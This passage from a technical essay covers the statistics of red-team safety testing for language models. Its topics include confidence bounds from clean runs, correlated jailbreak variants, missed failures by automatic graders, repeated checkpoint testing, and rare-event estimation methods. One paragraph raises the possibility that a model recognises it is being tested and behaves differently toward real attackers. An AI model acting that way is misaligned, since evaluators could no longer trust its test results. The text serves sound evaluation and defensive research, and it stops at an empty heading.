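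A strong initial belief can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), it could reduce the test mileage for self-driving cars to a feasible level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes versions of this approach for staged releases and for software that changes, where assessors reuse evidence from before an update if they can argue that the update was an improvement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a way for assessors to express doubt about whether the tests were independent.

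With twelve categories, a test with no failures can lower the conservative probability that every category is acceptable. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that every category has a failure rate of at most 0.1%. In the worst prior, the good model fails at 0.1% in all twelve categories, and the bad model fails at 1% in one category and never in the other eleven. The good model would pass all 3,600 prompts 2.7% of the time, and the bad one 4.9% of the time. Passing every prompt therefore lowers the conservative probability from 90% to 83%.

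More clean prompts would lower the probability further, because the good model's failure rates add up to 1.2% across the categories, compared with 1% for the other model. A longer clean run can favour the good model only if the assessor believes that every rate is below about a twelfth of the limit. If the assessor is instead 90% confident that every rate is at most 0.01%, the same run raises the probability to 99.2%.

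Few people would take that worst prior literally, and assessors could rule it out by justifying a further belief, such as that failures rarely concentrate in one category. Still, the calculation shows that the belief that matters most is whether many small failure rates could add up to more than the limit. If they could, confidence that each category is individually good is not enough to support the joint claim.

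### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Kaur separates the evidence in a test from the prior by comparing two possible failure rates, an unsafe one, u, and a safe one, s. After n clean prompts, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

((1 − u)/(1 − s))^n.

This factor is a likelihood ratio, and a value near 1 means the result hardly distinguishes the two rates. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77, so a reader who started at even odds would still put the chance of the unsafe 0.1% rate at 44%. Reducing the odds of the unsafe rate tenfold takes about 4,600 clean prompts.

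At these rates, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, since it multiplies the odds of the unsafe rate by 1.54. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, if the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, the two results are equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of about 0.13%. Above that, failures are common enough that a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure.

The number of prompts needed is approximately ln(F)/(u − s), where F is the desired reduction in the odds. Kaur uses this formula to show that if the largest feasible test has 100,000 independent prompts and the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, the test cannot even halve the odds when the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. Kaur argues that for hazards that might be rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

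These conclusions depend on the chosen pair of rates, as the table shows.

| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Change in the odds after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | × 0.95 | 23,004 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | × 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | × 0.63 | 2,558 |
| 0.1% | 0% | × 0.59 | 2,302 |
| 1% | 0.5% | × 0.073 | 458 |
| 1% | 0.05% | × 0.007 | 242 |

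For an unsafe rate of 0.1%, even using a perfect model as the alternative only halves the number of prompts needed, from 4,600 to 2,300. The boundary below which no feasible test helps also falls by at most half, so Kaur's pessimism about very rare hazards still holds with a more favourable alternative. Raising the unsafe rate to 1% makes much more difference, because the 520 prompts that barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.05% are strong evidence against 1%.

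People rarely believe that a failure rate must be one of two exact values. Under a uniform prior, 520 prompts without a failure raise the probability that the rate is below 0.1% from 0.1% to 41%, multiplying the odds by nearly 700. Most of that shift comes from ruling out very high failure rates, which nobody expected from a well-defended model. Kaur's comparison of two closely spaced rates avoids counting this as evidence of safety, but it leaves out the possibility that the model is far worse or far better than either rate.

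With this method, the release decision also depends on the prior. Kaur derives a hundredfold standard for a release that is a hundred times as bad as a delay. That figure assumes even odds before the test, because the required reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe is proportional to their initial value. A developer who starts at ten to one in favour of safety needs only a tenfold reduction, and so half as many prompts.

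With several categories, the evaluators must also specify how the unsafe model's failures are spread across them. If the unsafe model fails at 1% and the safe one at 0.5% in all twelve categories, the clean run of 3,600 prompts divides the odds that the tested model is the unsafe one by about 75 million. If the unsafe model fails at 1% in one category and matches the safe one in the rest, the same run divides those odds by 4.5.

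## Correcting for similar prompts, grader mistakes and repeated testing

The calculations so far assume that the 300 prompts in each category are independent, that the grader recognises every failure, and that evaluators test a finished model only once. Real tests seldom meet any of these conditions, and failing to meet any one of them makes the computed bound too low. In the running example, plausible corrections for all three raise the bound for a category with no recorded failures from 0.99% to about 5%.

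### Ten variants of one template

Harmful test prompts take time to write well, so testers often write a few and generate variants of them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 HarmBench prompts into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. A language model replaced the harmful words in each prompt with placeholders, translated the template, and filled the placeholders with other harmful terms (or harmless ones, for comparison). Each original prompt has up to 15 harmful variants per language.

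Variants of a template tend to fail together, because they share whatever got past the model's safeguards. The correlation ρ between the results of two variants measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 if the variants behave like independent prompts and 1 if all variants of a template always give the same result. With m variants per template, the variance of the number of failures is larger than for independent prompts by the factor

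1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of independent prompts.

Suppose the 300 prompts in a category consist of 30 templates with 10 variants each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent prompts. A clean result gives an upper bound of 1.9%, so the category no longer meets its 1% limit. The evaluators would need 57 templates, or 570 prompts, to meet it.

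Adding more variants of the same templates helps less and less, because the effective number of prompts can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ. For example, 30 templates count as at most 100 prompts when ρ = 0.3, and the 200 original prompts behind the multilingual benchmark count as at most 2,000 when ρ = 0.1.

Variants can still reveal weaknesses that the original prompts miss. The open model Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English originals, and that result alone would justify an upper bound of 1.5% on its rate of unsafe answers. But it gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated variants.

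The design effect describes the variance of a count, so for a clean result it is only an approximation. The beta-binomial model works with the chance of a clean result directly. It gives each template its own failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average failure rate is then a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). All m variants of a template pass with probability

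b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

Raising this to the power of 30 gives the chance that a category shows no failures. The upper bound is the average failure rate at which that chance is 5%.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of prompts | Bound from the design effect | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
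| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The design effect is the more cautious method here, since at ρ = 0.1 even the least favourable spread of failure rates across templates gives a bound of only about 1.5%. The value of ρ matters more than the choice of method, but a clean run provides no information about ρ, because a model that never fails produces a clean run whatever the value of ρ.

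Evaluators therefore have to estimate ρ from failures in an earlier run or in a weaker model. Suppose a weaker model fails on 10% of prompts overall, but when it fails on one variant of a template, it fails on 19% of the other variants. Then ρ is (0.19 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.1. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that the model fails on a second variant given that it failed on the first. For a real jailbreak template, that chance could easily be well above 10%.

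An estimate of ρ from one model may also not apply to another. Ghosh and colleagues describe a small study by the company PRISM Eval in which jailbreak techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. A reasonable practice is to publish the bound for several values of ρ, including one higher than the estimate.

### Several responses to the same prompt

Repeated responses to one prompt form a cluster, as variants of a template do. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* describes an automated test on a large set of harmful prompts, with regular manual checks of the results. In the version that Kaur discusses, the model gave five responses to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts failed, but the number of harmful responses is unknown.

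If only one of the five responses was harmful in each of the four cases, the model failed on 4 of 1,640 responses. Treating those responses as independent gives an upper bound of 0.56%. If all five were harmful each time, the responses to a prompt are effectively one trial, and the bound is 2.8%. Developers who sample several responses per prompt should therefore publish the total number of harmful responses.

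A more recent test raises the same problem. Anthropic gave the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 a set of 61 malicious coding requests and ran each one ten times. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points either way. If all ten runs of a request always had the same outcome, the margin would be 7.4 points. If the model had refused every time, the upper bound on its failure rate would be between 0.49% and 4.8%, depending on how independent the runs were.

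These margins are for claims about malicious coding requests in general. For a claim about those 61 requests alone, the ten runs of each are independent draws, so the smaller margin is enough. Repeating each request makes its result more precise, but it can't show how the model would respond to requests that weren't in the test.

The correlation also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 refused in 83.6% of runs, 6.7 percentage points below the other model. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap if all the runs were independent, but it could if every run of a given request had the same result. Both models received the same requests, so results for each request would allow a more precise comparison.

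### Weaknesses shared across categories

Reusing attack templates across categories weakens the bound on the average failure rate. In the earlier example, testers used each of 300 templates once in all twelve categories, and every template worked either everywhere or nowhere. Most real templates would work in some categories but not others. If r is the correlation between a template's results in different categories, the design effect for the whole run is 1 + 11r.

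| Correlation between categories, r | Bound on the average failure rate | Bound on the worst category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.17% | 0.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.54% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.99% |

The bound on the worst category doesn't change because it depends only on that category's 300 prompts. The bound on the average relied on all 3,600 prompts being independent, so its effective sample size could fall by up to eleven twelfths, to 300.

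Shared weaknesses also make the all-must-pass test easier for good models to pass. A model with a 0.1% failure rate in every category passes all twelve 2.7% of the time if the categories are independent, but 74% of the time if each template works in every category or in none.

Prompts from one template can be similar both within a category and between categories. Suppose each of 30 templates has ten variants in each of the twelve categories, or 120 prompts per template. If the correlation is 0.1 within a category and 0.05 between categories, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 110 × 0.05, or 7.4. The 3,600 prompts are then equivalent to about 490 independent ones, and the bound on the average failure rate is 0.62%. The bound on the worst category is 1.9%, the same as if no template were reused between categories.

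Kaur raises a more extreme possibility, that the model recognises it is being tested and follows a single strategy for the whole evaluation. All 3,600 responses would then depend on one decision. Neither bound would protect against this, because the model might behave differently towards real attackers, and more prompts of the same kind would not help.

### Failures that the grader misses

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures that it recognises. If the model fails at rate p, each prompt leads to a recognised failure with probability s × p. A clean result puts an upper bound on that product, so the bound on p itself is higher:

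p ≤ 3/(s × n), approximately.

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and the 158 effective prompts from before, the bound rises from 1.9% to 2.4%. (Multiplying the two corrections is slightly too cautious if the grader's misses are independent from one variant to the next.)

Evaluators also have to estimate the grader's sensitivity, usually by giving it responses that people have already identified as failures. If it detects 40 of 50, the best estimate is 0.8, but the true figure could plausibly be lower. To allow for this, they can divide the 5% error equally between the grader and the test. At 97.5% confidence, the lower bound on sensitivity is 0.66 and the multiplier for a clean result is 3.7 instead of 3.0. The upper bound on the failure rate then becomes 3.5%. If the grader detected 160 of 200, the bound would be 3.2%.

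A well-defended model rarely fails, so the known failures used to test the grader usually have to come from a weaker model. These may be more blatant than the new model's failures, which would make the grader seem more accurate than it will be on the new model. The problem is worse if developers used the same grader in training, because the new model may have learned to avoid only the failures that the grader detects. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a grader used for training passes its errors on to the model, and finds that automatic safety graders often disagree about individual responses.

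Graders can't assess some responses, for example because they are in code or break off halfway. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Security* that recording these as failed attacks biases the results, and that the bias affects the most evasive and most severe responses. Suppose a grader can't assess six of 300 responses and finds no failures among the rest. If the prompts are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99% when the six are counted as safe and 3.9% when they are counted as failures. People should read those six before anyone publishes a bound.

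A second grader can raise or lower sensitivity, depending on how evaluators use it. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and make independent mistakes. If a response counts as a failure when either grader flags it, the combined sensitivity is 0.96. If the second grader only rechecks what the first one flagged, it falls to 0.64. Noumi and colleagues show that the benefit of a second check disappears when the two graders make the same mistakes, which is likely when both are similar language models.

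Sensitivity can also vary between categories. Ghosh and colleagues report that, for the suicide and self-harm category, MLCommons asked psychiatrists to mark unacceptable responses that ordinary annotators might miss. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 over the whole test could have a sensitivity of 0.5 in that category and 0.83 in the other eleven. The bound for self-harm would then be 3.8%, before allowing for uncertainty about the grader. Evaluators who want to bound the worst category therefore need known failures from every category.

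### When the grader flags harmless responses

The bound from a clean run still holds if the grader raises false alarms, because they make a clean run less likely. But this also means that good models rarely have one. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a perfect model gets through 3,600 prompts without a flag only about 3% of the time.

Evaluators can have people review the flagged responses and discard the false alarms. This doesn't catch failures that the grader missed, and reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly clear one in ten of the true failures they review, a sensitivity of 0.8 drops to 0.72.

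AILuminate's designers accepted many false alarms to avoid missing failures. They adjusted the threshold at which each grading model classifies a response as unsafe, and combined the models in a way that prioritized a low rate of missed failures. Ghosh and colleagues consider the grader the largest source of error they observed, ahead of the choice of prompts and the randomness of the responses. They use the rates of missed failures and false alarms to draw an error band around each score, and a band can cover more than one grade.

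Most AILuminate grades compare a model with a reference system that the same grader scored, so much of the grader's error cancels out. The error doesn't cancel for the top grade, which has a fixed threshold of 0.1%. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, a model that gave only harmless responses would get about 120 flags on 12,000 prompts, ten times the number the top grade allows.

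Anthropic also grades its test of single harmful requests conservatively, and says that many of the responses it flagged discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. As Kaur notes, a stricter rule changes the measured failure rate. A test that finds no failures under a strict rule has also found no serious failures, since those would break the rule too. But failure rates from before and after a rule change are comparable only if the developer regrades the old results. When Anthropic upgraded one of the graders in its automated hacking test, it reran the test on three older models as well as the new one.

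### Correcting an automatic grader's score

When a test does find failures, evaluators can correct the measured rate for both kinds of mistake. The share of flagged responses consists of recognised failures and false alarms. If f is the false-alarm rate, that share is on average s × p + f × (1 − p), and solving for p gives

true failure rate = (share flagged − f)/(s − f).

For example, if a grader flags 3% of all responses, and it catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is about 2.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. The paper's confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the test results and the estimates of the grader's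 error rates.

If the grader flags no responses, the formula gives a negative failure rate, or zero if the grader also raises no false alarms on responses known to be harmless. The interval remains usable because Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary results to each count before computing it. Suppose a grader flags none of 300 independent responses, recognises 40 of 50 known failures and raises no false alarms on 500 harmless responses. The two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is then 0% to about 1.8%.

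Their advice on collecting human labels works less well for a safety test that finds no failures. They label a small pilot sample, then divide the remaining labels between harmful and harmless responses to make the interval as short as possible. In their variance formula, the square of the failure rate multiplies the uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity, so when failures are rare, almost all the labels go to harmless responses. An evaluator whose test found no failures needs most of the labels on harmful responses, because the bound depends on how many failures the grader misses.

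Prediction-powered inference, a newer alternative, combines automatic grades for every response with human labels for a random sample. It takes the grader's average and adds the average difference between the two sets of grades in the sample (human minus automatic). This uses the human labels efficiently when failures are common. When the grader finds no failures, the random sample will probably contain none either. If so, the correction and its standard error are both zero, and the interval shrinks to zero width, as ordinary error bars do.

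The two methods also require different human labels. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the test. Lee and colleagues show that it can become biased when the share of failures differs between the labelled responses and the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore suits safety evaluators, who often have to collect failures from a weaker model.

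However, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be very imprecise. The 2026 paper *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares methods for estimating how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. Its average Rogan–Gladen interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for prediction-powered inference. The formula divides by s − f, so every error becomes much larger when the grader flags failures only slightly more often than harmless responses. Evaluators with such a grader should replace it, since no correction will produce a useful bound.

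### Testing one checkpoint after another

Developers usually test several versions of a model, called checkpoints, before release. Suppose five checkpoints each have a failure rate of exactly 1% in one category and never fail in the others. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing a test with fresh prompts, so the chance that at least one passes is up to

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

If the developer releases the first checkpoint that passes, the consumer's risk rises from 5% to 23%, even though each test was sound. The all-must-pass rule does not prevent this, because the developer needs only one checkpoint to pass.

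Reusing the same prompts makes the problem worse. Suppose a checkpoint fails on three of 300 prompts, and the developer trains it to refuse those three and runs the same 300 again. The model will almost certainly pass them all, even if it still fails on 1% of the rest of the attack population. The 300 prompts no longer represent that population, because the developer has trained the model on the ones it failed. The training may well have fixed a wider weakness, but the developer needs new prompts to find out.

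Evaluators who retest a patched model should draw new templates, because new variants of the old templates are too similar to the earlier prompts. Similarly, when Neuwinger and colleagues divided their larger dataset into training and test prompts, they kept all prompts derived from the same original in the same set.

The same caution applies to changes in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic revised the system prompt for its own website after experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. With the revised prompt, the model behaved appropriately in 94% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 60% without a system prompt. If the experts found the weakness in those same conversations, the 94% partly reflects how well the new wording fits those particular conversations.

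To keep the overall risk at 5%, a developer can divide the permitted error between rounds of testing. With five planned rounds, each gets 1% and needs 459 clean prompts per category instead of 299. A developer who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous round's share for each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first round then needs 368 clean prompts per category, and each later round needs about 69 more than the one before.

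In the running example, the evaluators allotted a 2.5% error probability to the estimate of the grader's sensitivity. They can reuse that estimate in every round, so it counts only once. The five rounds share the other 2.5%, which makes the multiplier for each round 5.3. The upper bound for a clean category is then 5.3/(0.66 × 158), or about 5%. Restoring the 1% limit would take roughly 1,520 clean prompts per category, in 152 templates of ten.

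### Watching the results as they come in

Evaluators may also be tempted to keep testing a single model until the result looks good. Suppose they start with the sampling plan that allows no failures and, each time the model doesn't pass, move to the plan that allows one more failure, up to three. A model with a 1% failure rate then passes at one of the four checks about 11% of the time, although each plan alone has a consumer's risk just under 5%. The risk keeps rising with further checks, and the model would eventually pass if testing were unlimited.

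Clinical researchers traditionally correct for repeated testing by fixing a few interim checks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each. A more flexible method treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1% or more. Before testing, the evaluators choose a lower failure rate to bet on, say 0.1%, and start with one unit of imaginary money. Every safe response multiplies their money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and every failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, a loss of 90%.

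If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.999/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. At higher failure rates, the evaluators lose money on average. A 1939 theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that someone who starts with one unit and makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluators can therefore check after every prompt and accept the model as soon as they have 20 units, with a consumer's risk of at most 5%.

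Statisticians call the money an e-value, and its path over time an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models and stops grading once the estimate is precise enough. The table compares the betting method with the fixed plans.

| Failures | Prompts needed, number fixed in advance | Prompts needed when betting on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
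| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

For a given number of failures, the betting method needs more prompts, but testing a good model seldom reaches the later rows. A model with a 0.1% failure rate needs about 445 prompts per category on average, or 5,340 for all twelve, and will pass if testing continues long enough. The fixed plan with three allowed failures uses 9,276 prompts and passes the same model 91% of the time. The all-must-pass rule needs no further correction, so the evaluators can stop testing each category separately when its money reaches 20.

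Betting on a failure rate of zero takes 299 clean prompts, the same as the ordinary test, because (1/0.99)^299 is just above 20. An evaluator can therefore check a clean run after every prompt without needing more prompts. But the first failure loses all the money, so this bet suits only evaluators who would reject the model after any failure.

A confidence sequence extends the idea from one limit to all possible failure rates. The evaluators bet against every rate at once, and after each prompt the upper bound is the highest rate whose bet has not yet reached 20 units. All the bounds in the sequence are correct in at least 95% of tests, so the evaluators can stop at any time and publish the latest one. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) traces confidence sequences to work by Herbert Robbins in 1970 and Tze Leung Lai in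 1976.

These methods still need a fair bet at every step. After nine variants of a template have passed, the tenth is less likely to fail than a fresh prompt, so a bet at the usual odds that it will pass wins too often to be fair. Evaluators can avoid this by placing one bet per template that wins only if all the template's variants pass.

E-values don't remove the problem of testing many checkpoints either. The method in *CELEUS* assumes developers fix the model before anyone draws the test prompts, so a patched model must start again with one unit. If a developer plans to test five checkpoints, each must reach 100 units instead of 20 to keep the total risk at 5%.

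## Estimating failure rates too small to observe by direct sampling

No matter how evaluators schedule a test, they need at least 2,995,731 independent trials per category, all without a failure, to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. For all twelve categories, that is about 36 million trials. A limit of one in a million may still be too lenient for a popular model. At that rate, a model that handles a million such requests a day gives about one harmful response daily.

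When failures are too rare to observe by direct sampling, researchers have tried making them artificially common, building up to them in stages, and extrapolating from near misses. Most of these methods give only an estimate of the failure rate, but evaluators need an upper bound with a known confidence level to include a category in a joint confidence statement.

### One prompt or a population of prompts

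A harmful response can be rare because the model chooses its words partly at random and may answer a given prompt harmfully only once in 100,000 responses. It can also be rare because few prompts lead to it. For example, the model may fail every time on a kind of request that makes up one part in 100,000 of the attack population. A category's failure rate reflects both, because it averages each prompt's chance of a harmful response over the attack population.

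*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. The study gave 313 openly harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo 3 7B answered 0.3% harmfully. With 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests with Llama and 18% with Olmo.

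Small changes in wording can matter even more. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful response about once in a million tries. They then had another model reword the question in 25 ways, without trying to trick Phi-4. The estimate for the worst version was 19%.

Studying individual prompts more precisely therefore cannot replace testing more prompts. Even if the evaluators in the running example knew that none of a category's 300 prompts could produce a harmful response, the upper bound for the category would stay at 0.99%, unless they assumed something about how the risk varies between prompts.

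### Sampling from a model that fails more often

In importance sampling, evaluators alter the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, then sample from the altered version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful response by the probability that the original model gives exactly that response, divided by the probability that the altered model does. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of all sampled responses, estimates the original model's failure rate.

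Suppose a prompt has only two harmful answers, A and B, and the original model gives one or the other 0.01% of the time. The table shows two ways of altering the model.

| | Original model | Balanced alteration | Weight | Lopsided alteration | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.001% | 2% | 0.0005 | 20% | 0.00005 |
| Answer B | 0.009% | 18% | 0.0005 | 0.003% | 3 |

With the balanced alteration, about 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the estimate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000, or 0.01%. The estimate is within about 12% of the true value in 95% of tests. Direct sampling would need about 2.5 million responses to be as precise.

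The lopsided alteration also gives about 200 harmful responses in 1,000, but almost all of them are answer A. In 97% of tests, answer B never appears and the estimate is about 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate. In the other 3%, a single B, which has a weight of 3, raises the estimate to about 0.3%, thirty times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average but wrong in nearly every test. Evaluators would usually see about 200 harmful responses with identical weights, so they would have no reason to suspect a problem.

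Weights are harder to balance when responses are long, because each weight is a product with one factor per word. If the original model is 5% more likely than the altered one to produce each word of a 100-word response, the weight is 1.05^100, or about 130.

Angell and colleagues steer the model. They record its internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, take the average difference, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. To keep the weights stable, they can mix in the original model at every word or switch to it after the first few words. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

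With 1,000 steered responses per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct responses, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. However, the comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 direct responses was harmful, and those requests matter most after a clean test. For one of the requests, the estimate for Phi-4 is five in a trillion, which is too low for 10,000 direct responses to check.

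Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They trained the altered model to make the event more likely, and penalized it for moving too far from the original at each word. The penalty adjusted to how uneven the importance weights were. Their 319 events were mostly harmless, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, because the true probabilities of such events can be computed accurately even at one in a billion. The models were also small, namely GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (2.6 billion).

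In GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1,100 samples were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. The saving is about 950-fold when training the altered model is included. The method did less well when three words had to appear in any order. Direct sampling was more efficient for four of the five combinations tested, and the method's saving on the fifth and rarest was 11-fold.

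With only 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest GPT-2 events averaged a factor of about 15. Multiplying a new estimate by 15 would not reliably give a 95% upper bound, because that factor comes from events whose true probabilities were known and may not hold for a different kind of event, such as help with a weapon. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage" of routes to the event that the samples missed.

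### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones. It needs a score that rises as a response gets closer to failure. Evaluators might sample 1,000 responses and keep the 100 with the highest scores. From these they generate 1,000 new responses that all score at least as high as the lowest of the 100, usually by making small random changes and rejecting any that lower the score too far. They then keep the top tenth again, and continue until the threshold reaches failure. If a tenth of the responses pass each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million, from about 6,000 responses.

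The accuracy of the estimate depends on the score. If some failures develop from responses that score low until the last moment, the early stages discard those responses and the estimate is too low.

Structural engineers have used a version called subset simulation for more than two decades, with scores based on their knowledge of how structures fail. There is no obvious score for how close a chatbot is to a jailbreak, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from a neural network's internal representations of safe and failed cases.

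The first test of the method used an image classifier that sometimes misreads handwritten digits after small changes to the picture. The true error rate averaged 0.40% over 100 pictures. The method also gave 0.40%, while subset simulation with settings from earlier work gave 0.96%. This is a large improvement, but direct sampling can easily measure a rate of 0.4%.

For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues had one language model attack Llama 3.1 8B over up to 20 turns and computed the score from the internal activations of a third model, the grader. They assumed that between 0.1% and 10% of users are attackers. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about ±28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, so failures were rare only after they multiplied that rate by the assumed share of attackers. The experiment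 therefore provides little evidence about how well the method finds failures that almost never happen.

Wang and colleagues also prove what they call an upper envelope. If the estimate at each stage is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true failure rate. This gives a lower bound on the true rate, a twentieth of the estimate, although their appendix describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound. An estimate of zero would always satisfy the inequality, whatever the true rate was.

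*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also approaches rare outputs gradually, but without splitting. It estimates how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. A program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours difficult text. The program strengthens this bias in ten steps, and reweighting then removes it from the results.

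They generated roughly 400 million tokens, about as many as for direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. They also found that many of the extreme stories repeat one syllable dozens of times. The model assigns such text quite a high probability once the repetition has started.

Dorman and colleagues report 96% intervals, computed by resampling their independent runs. If every run misses the same kind of story, those intervals can be narrow and wrong. Dorman and colleagues caution that the intervals' true reliability needs careful interpretation, and that longer runs could substantially change the results for the rarest stories. Yang and colleagues applied Dorman's method to their own events, with somewhat more computing than their own method used. Dorman's method found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

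### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The methods so far mostly deal with a fixed prompt. In their 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton instead fixed one output token and estimated how often a randomly drawn prompt makes it the model's most likely next token. They used importance sampling to search for such prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extended the question to harmful behaviour and to far more prompts than a developer can test. For each prompt in a small test, they measured the chance that the model would produce the behaviour, even if that chance was tiny. They then used the ten riskiest prompts to predict the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger set.

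As a simplified example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts became ten times as rare. Jones and colleagues found that such patterns often continue. If this one does, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 0.2% chance of a harmful response, and one in 100,000 has at least a 1.7% chance. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts behind it. If the figure for one prompt in 1,000 had been twice as high, the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 3.9%.

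To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the bell curve.

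These forecasts are useful, but as upper bounds they would be wrong in about a third of cases instead of 5%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. They also assume that future prompts come from the same population as the tested ones, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. To save computation, most of their tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, so other wordings of the same instructions did not count.

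Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to count any harmful response. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into two groups, and the riskiest prompts in the smaller group (30%) predicted the risk in the larger group (70%) well. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result therefore does not show how well the method would predict the risk of entirely new requests.

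### Why a lower bound can prove danger but not safety

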